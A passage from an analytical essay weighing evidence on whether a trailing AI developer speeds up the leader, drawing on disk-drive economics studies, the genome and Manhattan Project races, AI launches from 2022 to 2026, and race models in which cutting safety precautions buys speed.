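Economists have studied hard disk drives more than almost any other technology race. Progress is easy to measure by how much data fits on a given area of disk. The industry also had many more competitors than the processor market. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), several dozen companies made disk drives at times, and the leading producers changed several times in forty years.

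Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive companies trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory predicts. He accounted for other possible explanations, including differences in technological opportunity and in how easily companies could raise money. The pattern was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, for example among companies that made drives for their own computers.

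*Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, a study of disk drive makers worldwide from 1965 to 1998, had a similar result. The companies with the best technology in one year were less likely to advance in the next than those right behind them. Companies further back also survived longer than they would in a winner-take-all race. A footnote in *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) lists two more studies, Khanna (1995) and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004), in which challengers had more incentive to innovate than the leaders.

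These findings do not show that the challengers made the leader faster. A company is often in front because it has just launched something, so its next advance may naturally come later than its rivals'. Catching up can also be easier than leading. If the trailing company improves by 40% and the leader by 20%, the frontier moves only 20% unless the trailing company ends up ahead.

*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a model of technology races on the disk drive industry from 1977 to 1997. In the model, small companies bring their own inventions to market when they start a new generation of products or improve a young one. In an established generation, they license their inventions to others, and the leaders tend to stay in front. A trailing company is therefore a bigger threat when the technology is about to change.

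Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used data from 1981 to 1998 to study why established companies were slower than newcomers to adopt a new type of hard disk drive. Established companies had a reason to wait because new drives would take sales from their old ones, which is called the replacement effect. In a 2013 draft, Igami found that these companies were reluctant to innovate even though they could do so more cheaply and had strong reasons to get in first. The threat to their existing sales explained at least 51% of the difference in timing.

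Intel's new chips also took sales from its old ones, but in Goettler and Gordon's economic model, Intel's bigger problem was customers who bought nothing. An AI company whose new model mostly replaces its old one is in some ways more like the disk drive makers, although a much better model can also attract customers who had no use for the old one.

### How many rivals are enough?

*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) tested how much the number of competitors matters, using the disk drive industry from 1996 to 2016. The number of companies fell from about a dozen to three over that period, mostly through mergers.

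They first estimated each company's costs from its market share, assuming that companies with lower costs sell more. They then estimated the costs of innovating, merging and entering the market by looking at when companies did each. If companies often merged for a small gain in profit, for example, merging must have been cheap. With these estimates, they could calculate how strong a company's incentive to innovate would be with any number of rivals.

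In a 2016 draft, Igami and Uetake found that the incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of companies increased from one to three. Beyond three, each extra rival slightly increased the incentive for the most productive companies but often reduced it for the weakest. Extra rivals also kept raising the incentive in the early years, when companies could still expect many years of profit, but often lowered it in the late ones. In a summary for LSE, Igami and Uetake explained that a strong company doesn't care whether its thirteenth competitor survives, and a weak one that expects to quit sees no point in investing.

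These results support the view that other AI companies would keep up the pressure if one disappeared, as long as the leader still had at least two close rivals.

The effect on actual progress was smaller than the effect on incentives. In 2019 slides, Igami and Uetake compared simulated industries under different merger rules. Companies made about 45 innovations in total if the authorities allowed every merger, even to monopoly. They made about 49 if mergers could not leave fewer than three companies, and about 50 if the minimum was six. The most advanced company's average technology level differed by less than 1% between these rules. But monopoly came late, if at all, in these simulations. The industry had almost six companies on average even when every merger was legal, so the comparison is weak evidence about an industry with only one company from the start.

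A more serious limitation is that the innovations Igami and Uetake studied were improvements that made drives cheaper to produce. They assumed that the amount of data a disk could hold would keep doubling about once a year, whatever the companies did. The AI equivalent would be a study of making an existing model cheaper to run, which assumes that capability grows regardless of what developers do.

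*Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) studied new products directly, using the mergers that reduced the number of disk drive makers from five to three in 2011 and 2012. It compared what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the mergers. Research spending rose and patents fell, which the researchers think was mostly because companies stopped duplicating each other's work and stopped filing patents to block rivals. Seagate and Toshiba launched more new models than expected, and Western Digital launched fewer.

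Competition authorities made Western Digital run the business it had bought as a separate operation for years, while Seagate could combine its engineers with Samsung's. This may explain why Seagate got more out of its research. A merger removes a competitor but keeps its people and knowledge in the industry. If Anthropic closed and OpenAI hired its researchers, the result might be more like Seagate's merger than like a world in which Anthropic had never existed. But Bennato and colleagues cite three studies of drug company mergers, covering 27, 65 and 165 deals, that all found less innovation afterwards on average.

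### The British industry data

The best-known evidence for the inverted U comes from the same 2005 paper by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues that set out the step-by-step model. To find out whether industries innovate more as competition gets tougher, they used data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 companies listed in London, grouped into 17 industries. They measured innovation by counting American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, because companies that face tough competition can't charge much more than their costs.

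"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell. The curve was steeper in industries where companies had similar technology, as the paper's theory predicts. The study measured competition by profit margins, which successful innovation can itself raise, so it also tested changes in competition that came from outside the industry, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the opening of the European single market, and found the same pattern.

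Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, used a similar approach with American manufacturing companies and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. He suggested that British companies may have been closer to each other in technology, which would give them more reason to innovate to escape competition. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship*, reanalyzed the British data and found that the relationship changed in the early 1980s, when the United States strengthened its patent system. Innovation rose with competition before the change, but the two had no clear relationship afterward.

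The results could differ because the studies cover different industries. Goettler and Gordon found that two companies might innovate more or less than one, depending on what buyers wanted and how easily companies could copy each other. A study that averages over cars, chemicals and textiles can miss these differences. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation. Bennato and colleagues point out that many never lead to a product and that companies file some to keep competitors out. An AI company could also make a large advance without patenting anything.

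The British study measures how tough competition is across an industry, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a particular company in second place. Even if the inverted U is reliable, it would not show what happens when one company disappears. A change in the law can make two rivals compete harder without narrowing the gap between them, and a third can enter without changing anyone's profit margin.

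### A laboratory experiment

An experiment can avoid some of these problems because researchers set how much competition each person faces. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, had people play a version of the step-by-step game for money. Players paid for a chance to move their technology up one step. The researchers increased competition by reducing what two players earned when their technology was level.

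Tougher competition led tied players to invest more and trailing players to invest less, especially when the game was short. It also reduced the time pairs spent tied. All three results match the theory. They are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the industry data because players' success could not affect how much competition they faced.

But the experiment tests whether people respond to the incentives in the model, not whether a real industry has those incentives. The players knew what being level would pay them, while an AI company has to guess, and to consider whether its investors will pay for another model. Making competition tougher also differs from adding a competitor, as in the British data. The experiment is consistent with the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic push each other when they are level, but it helps little in predicting what either would do with a long lead.

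### The race for the human genome

Races outside ordinary markets can show how a leader reacts when a rival suddenly appears. The Human Genome Project, a public effort by laboratories in several countries, began in 1990 with a plan to read the entire human genetic sequence by 2005. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and an equipment maker, Perkin-Elmer, announced a new company, later named Celera, that would do it by 2001. The company had not yet sequenced any of the human genome, but it planned to use a faster method and hundreds of new machines.

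The public project changed its schedule within months.

| When the plan was made | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before Celera | Not in the plan | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The two groups announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000. The genome race is the clearest case in this section of a leader that hurried because of a rival. The heads of the public project worried that a private company would own the genome or restrict access to it, so they had a strong reason to publish first.

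The draft came out earlier mostly because the project published an unfinished version, with gaps and errors, and completed it later. But the finished sequence also arrived two years ahead of the original plan, probably in part because the work itself sped up. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the work, greatly increased its funding within days of Venter's announcement. The American part of the project also concentrated its work in a few large centres.

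Competition from Celera doesn't explain all of the two years by which the Human Genome Project beat its 2005 target. Better sequencing machines were on the way, and Perkin-Elmer sold them to the public laboratories as well. Some of the project's leading scientists had proposed a faster, rougher approach in the mid-1990s. Without Celera, the project might still have finished before 2005, though perhaps not by 2003.

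The public genome project could also speed up because its funders could give it more money and its scientists could accept a rougher first version. An AI company that is already buying every chip it can get has less room to speed up, though it could still release a model with less testing, much as the genome project released a draft with gaps.

### The race against a German bomb

In the 1940s, the United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was much further behind than the Americans thought. Scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build one, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. By the time the American effort became a huge industrial project in 1942, German officials had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. Germany kept a small research programme, but the Americans did not know how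 small it was.

In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team in Strasbourg seized papers showing that German work on an atomic bomb was still at an early stage. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Manhattan Project, the American bomb effort, continued at full speed. It tested its first bomb on 16 July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left the project because there was no longer a German bomb to fear, departing in late 1944.

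Germany was a weak rival, but it started a race because the Americans believed it was a serious one. The race didn't end when they learned how weak Germany was. By then the United States was hoping to use the atomic bomb against Japan, some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union, and the government had spent an enormous amount of money on a project that was close to success.

A wartime government is very different from a company, and the project had another enemy to turn to. But the case suggests that removing a rival may not undo the effect of adding one. A trailing AI developer might push the leader to raise billions of dollars and build new data centres. If the trailing developer then closed, the leader would still have the data centres, and investors waiting for a return.

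### Leaders, followers and whole industries

Only a few of these findings are about how a leader responds to a rival. Goettler and Gordon found that an established leader might innovate slightly more without its rival. Intel's reaction to Ryzen is hard to separate from its manufacturing problems. The genome project moved faster after Celera arrived. In the Manhattan Project, the leader reacted to a rival that was barely competing. Igami and Uetake's results for the most productive companies are also relevant to leaders, but only to how fast they cut costs.

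Lerner's study and the longer history of disk drives suggest that a company in second place is likely to innovate a lot, but this speeds up the frontier directly only if the company passes the leader. If Anthropic kept a promise never to do that, this evidence would give little reason to expect a faster frontier. Igami's work on newcomers also concerns companies that released new technology before the established ones did.

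The British data and the attempts to repeat the study cover whole industries, and the 2018 experiment covers players who were level with a rival or behind. This evidence is more useful for judging whether competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google speeds up AI as a whole than for judging how much any one company adds to that speed.

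## Evidence on speed from AI developers since 2022

The record of AI companies is short, but it is more direct evidence than the record of processor or disk drive makers. Observers have linked each of the following launches or announcements to something a competitor had just done.

| What the rival did | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI heard of Anthropic's chatbot, mid-November 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | About two weeks |
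| OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Google's Bard, March 2023 | Under four months |
| DeepSeek launched R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI promised to bring releases forward, 27 January | A week |
| Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 days |
| Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Same day |
| OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | 19 days |
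| Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying users, 10 November 2026 | One day |

A new model usually takes many months to build, so in nearly all these cases the second company must already have had most of what it released. Pressure from a rival could have brought the release forward, but these cases give little evidence about whether it sped up development. In some of them, the company that hurried was trying to catch up with the leader.

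### ChatGPT and the winter that followed

The best evidence that a trailing developer hurried a leader is a June 2026 Reuters report on the launch of ChatGPT, carried by Inside Retail and based on four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, the company heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four people remembered the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, three and a half months before GPT-4.

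Earlier accounts agree that OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT late. According to Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the final call with two weeks left in November, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. It had already built much of the system but had not tested its security, so it spent much of the sprint looking for weaknesses. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* describes an executive meeting some weeks earlier that was entirely about whether to release the tool. In a post marking ChatGPT's third birthday, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release it.

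These accounts differ on whether Altman or Schulman made the decision, though Altman could have set the deadline and Schulman confirmed it. It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done without the rumours; it might have waited until March or dropped the project. Reuters's sources were anonymous and spoke more than three years later, when the two companies were competing for the same investors. Still, four people gave the same explanation, and it fits the abrupt change of plan.

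Anthropic had not yet released anything and was holding Claude back, partly for fear of starting a race. A rumour was apparently enough to start one anyway. Anthropic could have prevented this only by keeping Claude completely secret or not building it, and a policy of never launching first would not have been enough.

ChatGPT was a new way to use technology that OpenAI mostly had already, so the direct effect of competition was an earlier release. The indirect effect may have been larger. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* reports that the chatbot reached a million users in five days, after which Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and Chinese technology companies rushed to build chatbots. If a March launch would have set off the same boom, Anthropic brought it forward by a few months. That could have a lasting effect on the rate of progress only if the early money helped companies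 build better AI, which then brought in more money.

Google's response to ChatGPT that winter is a case of a leader speeding up a company behind it. Google declared a "code red", its term for an internal emergency. In early 2023, The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* described Alphabet's shareholders as waiting to hear the company's answer to ChatGPT. Google launched Bard in March. According to an article posted by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

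Google had presented LaMDA, the language model behind the first version of Bard, in 2021, so Bard's launch was again mostly a release date effect. Google's next steps look more like a rate effect. It merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023 and put enormous resources into Gemini. But this work first moved the frontier, by Epoch AI's index, in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top place. Even with its money and staff, Google needed more than two years after it became alarmed to produce a leading model, which gives some idea of how slowly a rate effect shows up.

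### DeepSeek and OpenAI's code red

DeepSeek was some way behind OpenAI when it released R1, a model that reasons step by step and was cheap to use. DeepSeek's app became the top free app in Apple's App Store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Altman responded that OpenAI would deliver much better models and that "we will pull up some releases". In another post, quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, he wrote that the company would "mostly" continue with its research roadmap.

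Heads of leading companies rarely say outright that a rival has changed their schedule. Taken at his word, Altman was describing a release date effect and denying most of a rate effect. But it's hard to find the releases that moved. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already shown to the public. OpenAI released a small version, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had said in December that it planned to do so around then. The full o3 came out on 16 April, eleven weeks after Altman's promise. He may have had other products in mind, or he may mainly have wanted to reassure customers and investors.

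The second case began when Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, Altman declared a code red of his own. Tom's Hardware (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that he asked staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and to set other projects aside. According to Fortune (2025), he also used the memo to promise a new reasoning model, due the following week, that had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and regained the lead.

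OpenAI appears to have lost its lead and responded within a month. Its executives said the model was not a response to Gemini 3, since the company develops several releases at once and had worked on this one for many months (Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025)). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer business, acknowledged that the code red had helped with the release but said it was not why the model came out that week.

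Outside testing supports OpenAI's denial, which would be weak evidence on its own because companies don't like to admit that they panicked. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that companies such as Notion and Shopify had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, and concluded that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red. Google's launch could therefore have moved the release by a few weeks at most. Launch dates can't rule out that OpenAI hurried earlier because it expected a strong Gemini.

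The code red moved staff and computing power within OpenAI towards making ChatGPT faster and more reliable, which does not necessarily make the best model more capable. The company delayed several other projects to do this. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and that he expected the code red to end in January.

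Gemini 3 may have had more influence as a source of information. Google's researchers said they had improved *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, which many people in the field had thought had little room left for improvement. Kahn mentions speculation that this caught OpenAI off guard. A rival's success can show a leader which line of research still produces gains, and that could speed up later models even if the leader felt no commercial pressure.

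### Launches days apart in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 5 February 2026. Neither had time to build a model in response to the other's, so rivalry could explain at most the choice of date. Anthropic also had its own reason to want to be in the news that week. Fortune reported that it had spent millions of dollars on Super Bowl advertisements, and the game was three days away.

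The September case is better sourced. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and it quickly won business customers. Later that month, a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited three sources saying that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter it. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expense management company, compared with 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, customers spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time in over two and a half years. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September.

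Anthropic was already evaluating the next model's safety when Reuters's sources spoke, so it had presumably finished most of the work. The decision was about when to release the model. Amodei had called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down, but the pressure to launch was strong enough that the company considered launching anyway. It is less clear which company was following the other, because Anthropic still had the larger revenue while OpenAI had the newer and more popular model.

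In late October, Google gave early access to Gemini 4 Carbon to organisations that defend against cyberattacks, and described this as a deliberate approach to the rollout. The model ranked first on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, one point ahead of Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Thirteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all its paying users, with a score of 65 against Carbon's 59. Google opened Carbon to paying customers the next day. Xataka's *Google tuvo el mejor modelo de IA durante trece días*, a Spanish report, said that Anthropic seemed to have forced Google to act.

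If so, Anthropic changed who could use Carbon and when, but not how capable it was. Or Google may have planned the date in advance, since a public launch involves prices, documentation and several separate products, which are hard to prepare overnight.

Launches are now so frequent that a short gap between two companies' releases is weak evidence that one was reacting to the other. If three companies each released an important model every two months on average, at random and independently, the chance that at least one of the other two would release something within three weeks of any given launch would still be about 50%. A single company's releases are sometimes less than two months apart. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1.

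The models' *knowledge cutoffs*, the dates at which their training data end, roughly indicate when the work began. TecAdmin gives 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, and June for Fable 5.2. The data for OpenAI's model therefore ended six months before its launch and about three weeks before Anthropic released the first Fable 5. Anthropic's data ended well before GPT-6 Astra appeared. Later stages of training can still respond to a rival, and companies sometimes build several versions on one set of data, so a cutoff doesn't date the whole project. But these cutoffs make it even less likely that a response within days involved much new research.

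### A contest over coding

The most plausible effect of competition on the speed of progress since 2022 came from a more gradual change than any of these launches. Second Thoughts describes OpenAI as lacking focus during three years without a serious challenger, when it had plans for videos, wearable devices, shopping agents and a social network. Meanwhile, Anthropic concentrated on business customers, and in late 2025 it released a major update to Claude Code, a tool that lets its models carry out long programming tasks. OpenAI then moved more resources into its own coding tool, Codex, and had closed much of the gap by the spring of 2026.

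This fits the argument that a company with a comfortable lead loses focus until a rival gets close. Coding is also an unusually important capability, because AI companies use coding tools in their own research. If Anthropic's success led OpenAI to improve its coding models a few months sooner, those models could have helped build the next ones, and the gain might grow.

OpenAI might have made the same move without Anthropic, because coding tools earn a lot of money and help with research regardless of who else sells them. Claude Code's success showed how large the market was, but OpenAI would probably have discovered that eventually on its own. OpenAI also had to take the resources from other work, which may have progressed more slowly as a result.

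OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. Reuters reported that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Each company has shaped the other's priorities, which makes the frontier broader and may make it advance faster. A trailing developer can therefore affect the leader by showing what is possible, even if it never takes the lead overall.

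### The faster pace since April 2024

Some writers go further and say the rivalry has sped up progress in general. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the rift between Anthropic and OpenAI for a "race-like dynamic" in which models keep getting more powerful. The closest thing to a test of this claim is Epoch AI's index, which shows progress becoming almost twice as fast after April 2024.

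The timing fits the pressure argument very well. GPT-4 had led for almost a year when Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 4 March 2024. OpenAI regained the lead 36 days later, just as the faster pace began.

The April 2024 change in the trend of scores came too close to OpenAI's loss of first place to look like a response to it. Extra spending on research would have taken time to produce results, as it did at Google, and models released in the spring of 2024 came from decisions made in 2023 or earlier, when OpenAI's lead looked safest. OpenAI may have expected the lead to shrink and invested early, but in that case the date on which it lost the lead isn't important, and the match with April 2024 is partly luck. April 2024 is also an estimate, based on where two straight lines best fit the scores. So few models set records before 2024 that the real change could have come some months earlier or later.

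Other things changed at about the same time. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and reasoning models like it soon brought better results in mathematics and coding. In May 2023, long before Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI had published research on rewarding correct reasoning steps. Installed AI computing capacity also grew fast. Second Thoughts estimates that it doubles every seven months, so it more than triples every year. The success of ChatGPT had also brought in far more money.

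These explanations can overlap with competition. If investors paid for more chips because several companies had a chance of winning, then competition sped up the frontier by increasing computing power. If they paid because AI products were selling well and chip factories had spare capacity, they would have paid for the same chips whether there was one developer or five. The index would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

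Progress since April 2024 does not fit the pressure argument especially well. Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot all moved closer to the frontier, which should have increased the pressure, but the frontier kept advancing at a roughly constant rate. On the index, it gained 20 points in the nearly 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about 18 a year, and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Fable 5, or about 15 a year. There is no sign of acceleration in these figures, and with uncertainties of around three points on a single score, no clear slowdown.

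One good reply is that extra rivals may add little once a leader has two or three, as in the disk drive industry. Another is that progress may get harder as models improve, so a constant rate would require growing effort, which competition could be supplying. Neither is easy to check with one series of scores whose trend changes only once.

### Chips, contracts and capacity

A leader can speed up only if it has the resources to do so. Second Thoughts attributes much of the pace since 2022 to resources that already existed. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year and could switch to making AI chips. Huge amounts of text existed in digital form, and most office work had moved to computers. A single developer could have used all of these resources, though perhaps not as quickly.

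By 2026 the spare capacity had largely gone. Rental prices for four-year-old Nvidia chips were rising because customers wanted every available chip, and memory was also running short. Mint reported that demand for Claude Code in the spring caused frequent outages and a computing shortage at Anthropic. The company had an operating loss of $567 million between July and September, when its spending on short-term computing power rose, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut*.

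In a shortage like this, a leading developer worried about a rival can outbid other buyers for chips, or lose some revenue by moving chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI signed for data centres years ahead, and by one estimate in Second Thoughts, it has contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic. Those contracts will affect its pace for years, regardless of what a rival launches next month. But rivalry may well have influenced OpenAI's decision to sign them, so they limit the short-term effect of competition more than the long-term effect.

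What happened to xAI's chips is one small piece of evidence about where a trailing developer's resources go. xAI built a giant data centre, Colossus 1, in record time, but its models didn't attract enough use to fill it. By the spring of 2026 it was handing the data centre over to Anthropic, one of the two leading companies. Once the data centre was built, xAI's weakness as a competitor gave a leader more computing power, but if xAI had never entered the field, someone else might have bought those chips earlier.

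AI developers can also make progress without more chips. Second Thoughts estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold each year, largely because researchers find more efficient methods. Competition could affect how hard researchers look for these methods, and so could the chip shortage, since a company that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to get more out of those it has.

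### Pressure from investors

Investors can push a company to move faster even when it has no close rival. At the time of its code red, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed its subscription revenue to keep growing. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that some months later its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether it could pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't accelerate. A company that has already promised to buy chips has to keep selling better products to pay for them. OpenAI would still owe that money if Anthropic didn't exist, although it might find it easier to pay if it had Anthropic's customers.

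A close rival increases this pressure because investors can compare the two companies and move their money. For example, in September 2026, Astra's popularity led some investors to question Anthropic's position as the main supplier of AI to businesses. Others saw little threat because large companies are slow to change suppliers. But Axios found that several corporate IT departments were avoiding long commitments to any model so that they could switch.

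The two companies also raced to sell shares to the public. In May, many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic filed on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. Reuters reported that when Friar doubted whether OpenAI could be ready so quickly, Altman told her to find a way or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) attributed the hurry to the advantage that the first company to list would have in securing chips, data centres and staff. According to DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026), each company hoped to use the money to build more powerful AI faster than the other.

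This could come to affect the rate of progress, because a stock market listing can raise far more than earlier funding rounds. Anthropic expected to raise up to $100 billion. But while chips are scarce, some of that money will only affect which company gets them.

A stock market listing can also affect launch dates. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 a week before its planned market debut, when a strong new model would have been useful even without competitors. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in the week Anthropic had chosen for the debut. OpenAI might have meant to draw attention away from it, but nobody has reported that this was its intention.

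Investors don't always want AI companies to develop new models faster. Rising interest rates in 2026 made them worry more about when these companies would become profitable, and Anthropic debated how to balance spending on new models against profit. An investor who wants profits next year may prefer that a company earn more from its current model before it pays for another. Competition from cheap Chinese models can add to that caution, because it lowers what the next model is likely to earn. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying that worries about AI safety made it a bad time.

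### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing facts are the dates on which companies finish their models. Suppose a leader finishes one model on 1 January and the next on 1 July, and normally waits three months before releasing each. It would release them on 1 April and 1 October, six months apart. If a rival appears and the leader cuts the second wait to one month, it releases the second model on 1 August, four months after the first. The leader seems to have become 50% faster, but its engineers still took six months. If it keeps to the shorter wait, the following model arrives six months later and the apparent gain in speed disappears.

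A few such dates are public. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release. If leading companies had cut the wait between training and release from seven months to one between the springs of 2024 and 2026, the public would have seen 30 months of progress in 24. The frontier would then have appeared to move 25% faster, much less than the near doubling that Epoch AI measured. Shorter waits alone are unlikely to explain the change, though they could account for part of it.

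Internal schedules would help too. They would show a release date effect if a company launched earlier than it had planned in writing before news of a rival. The March 2023 plan for OpenAI's chat assistant is the only example so far with much detail, and it comes from people's memories. Budgets would be the best records for finding a rate effect, because they would show whether a company hired more researchers or gave them more chips after a rival caught up, and whether those people and chips came from other work on advanced AI or from outside the field.

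Even better evidence would come from a time when a rival weakened for reasons unconnected with the leader. This happened briefly in June 2026. Days after Anthropic launched the first Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them, and the company withdrew both models for some weeks. OpenAI therefore faced less competition through no action of its own. If OpenAI's planned launch dates slipped during those weeks, that would be good evidence of a release date effect. A rate effect would be much harder to detect, because OpenAI knew that Anthropic still had the models and could expect it to release them again.

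## Race models and an experiment in which speed costs safety

A few models of AI races include the risk of disaster, which most economic models of innovation omit. In these models, a developer can get ahead by accepting more risk, and a rival gives it a reason to do so. The models differ most in whether developers can watch each other and respond.

### How a small lead makes the leader less careful

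*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of *safety* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

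A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value a team places on another team's success depends on *enmity*, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is

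safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is the difference in capability between the winner and the runner-up. Suppose enmity is 0.5. With a small lead of 0.05, the winner's safety is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. With a large lead of 0.4, its safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%.

The threat from the runner-up explains the formula. Suppose the team with the small lead chose a safety level of 0.3. The runner-up could win by choosing a level just under 0.25, and winning that way would be worth about 0.25 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.15 (a 30% chance of a success that the runner-up values half as much as its own), so the runner-up would cut its safety and win. The leader prevents this by lowering its own safety level to 0.1. The runner-up would then have to go below 0.05 to win, and it would gain nothing by doing so.

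The runner-up never builds anything in this model, but it determines how careful the leader is. If the runner-up disappeared and the next team was 0.4 behind the leader, the chance of disaster would fall from 90% to 20%. If the next team was level with the runner-up, nothing would change. So the argument that someone else would apply the same pressure works for safety too. A runner-up that had credibly promised never to win would not undercut the leader, so the leader could ignore it.

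The scores only decide who finishes first, so the model has no bearing on how soon AI arrives. It covers conduct but not speed.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the typical lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average lead is 0.17 with two teams and 0.08 with five. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with the same range and an enmity of 0.5.

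| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that can't tell whether it has a close rival lacks the reason to cut precautions that a known close rival would give it. They also found that extra teams, which usually make the race more dangerous, make it safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

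Safety can also suffer because it competes with speed for people and chips. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that divide scarce resources between the two. They found that when more companies share the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

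In a hypothetical case, a company with 100 researchers might put 60 on speed and 40 on safety. If it split into two companies of 50, each might put 40 on speed, for a total of 80. A split can therefore move researchers from safety to speed, which weakens the argument that dividing researchers between companies slows progress.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Presumably they race because a rival would otherwise reach AGI and expose them to the same danger. In the model, mergers and limits on resources can help in some circumstances, and so can adding another competitor, if it is a cautious public developer.

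### When two companies can slow down together

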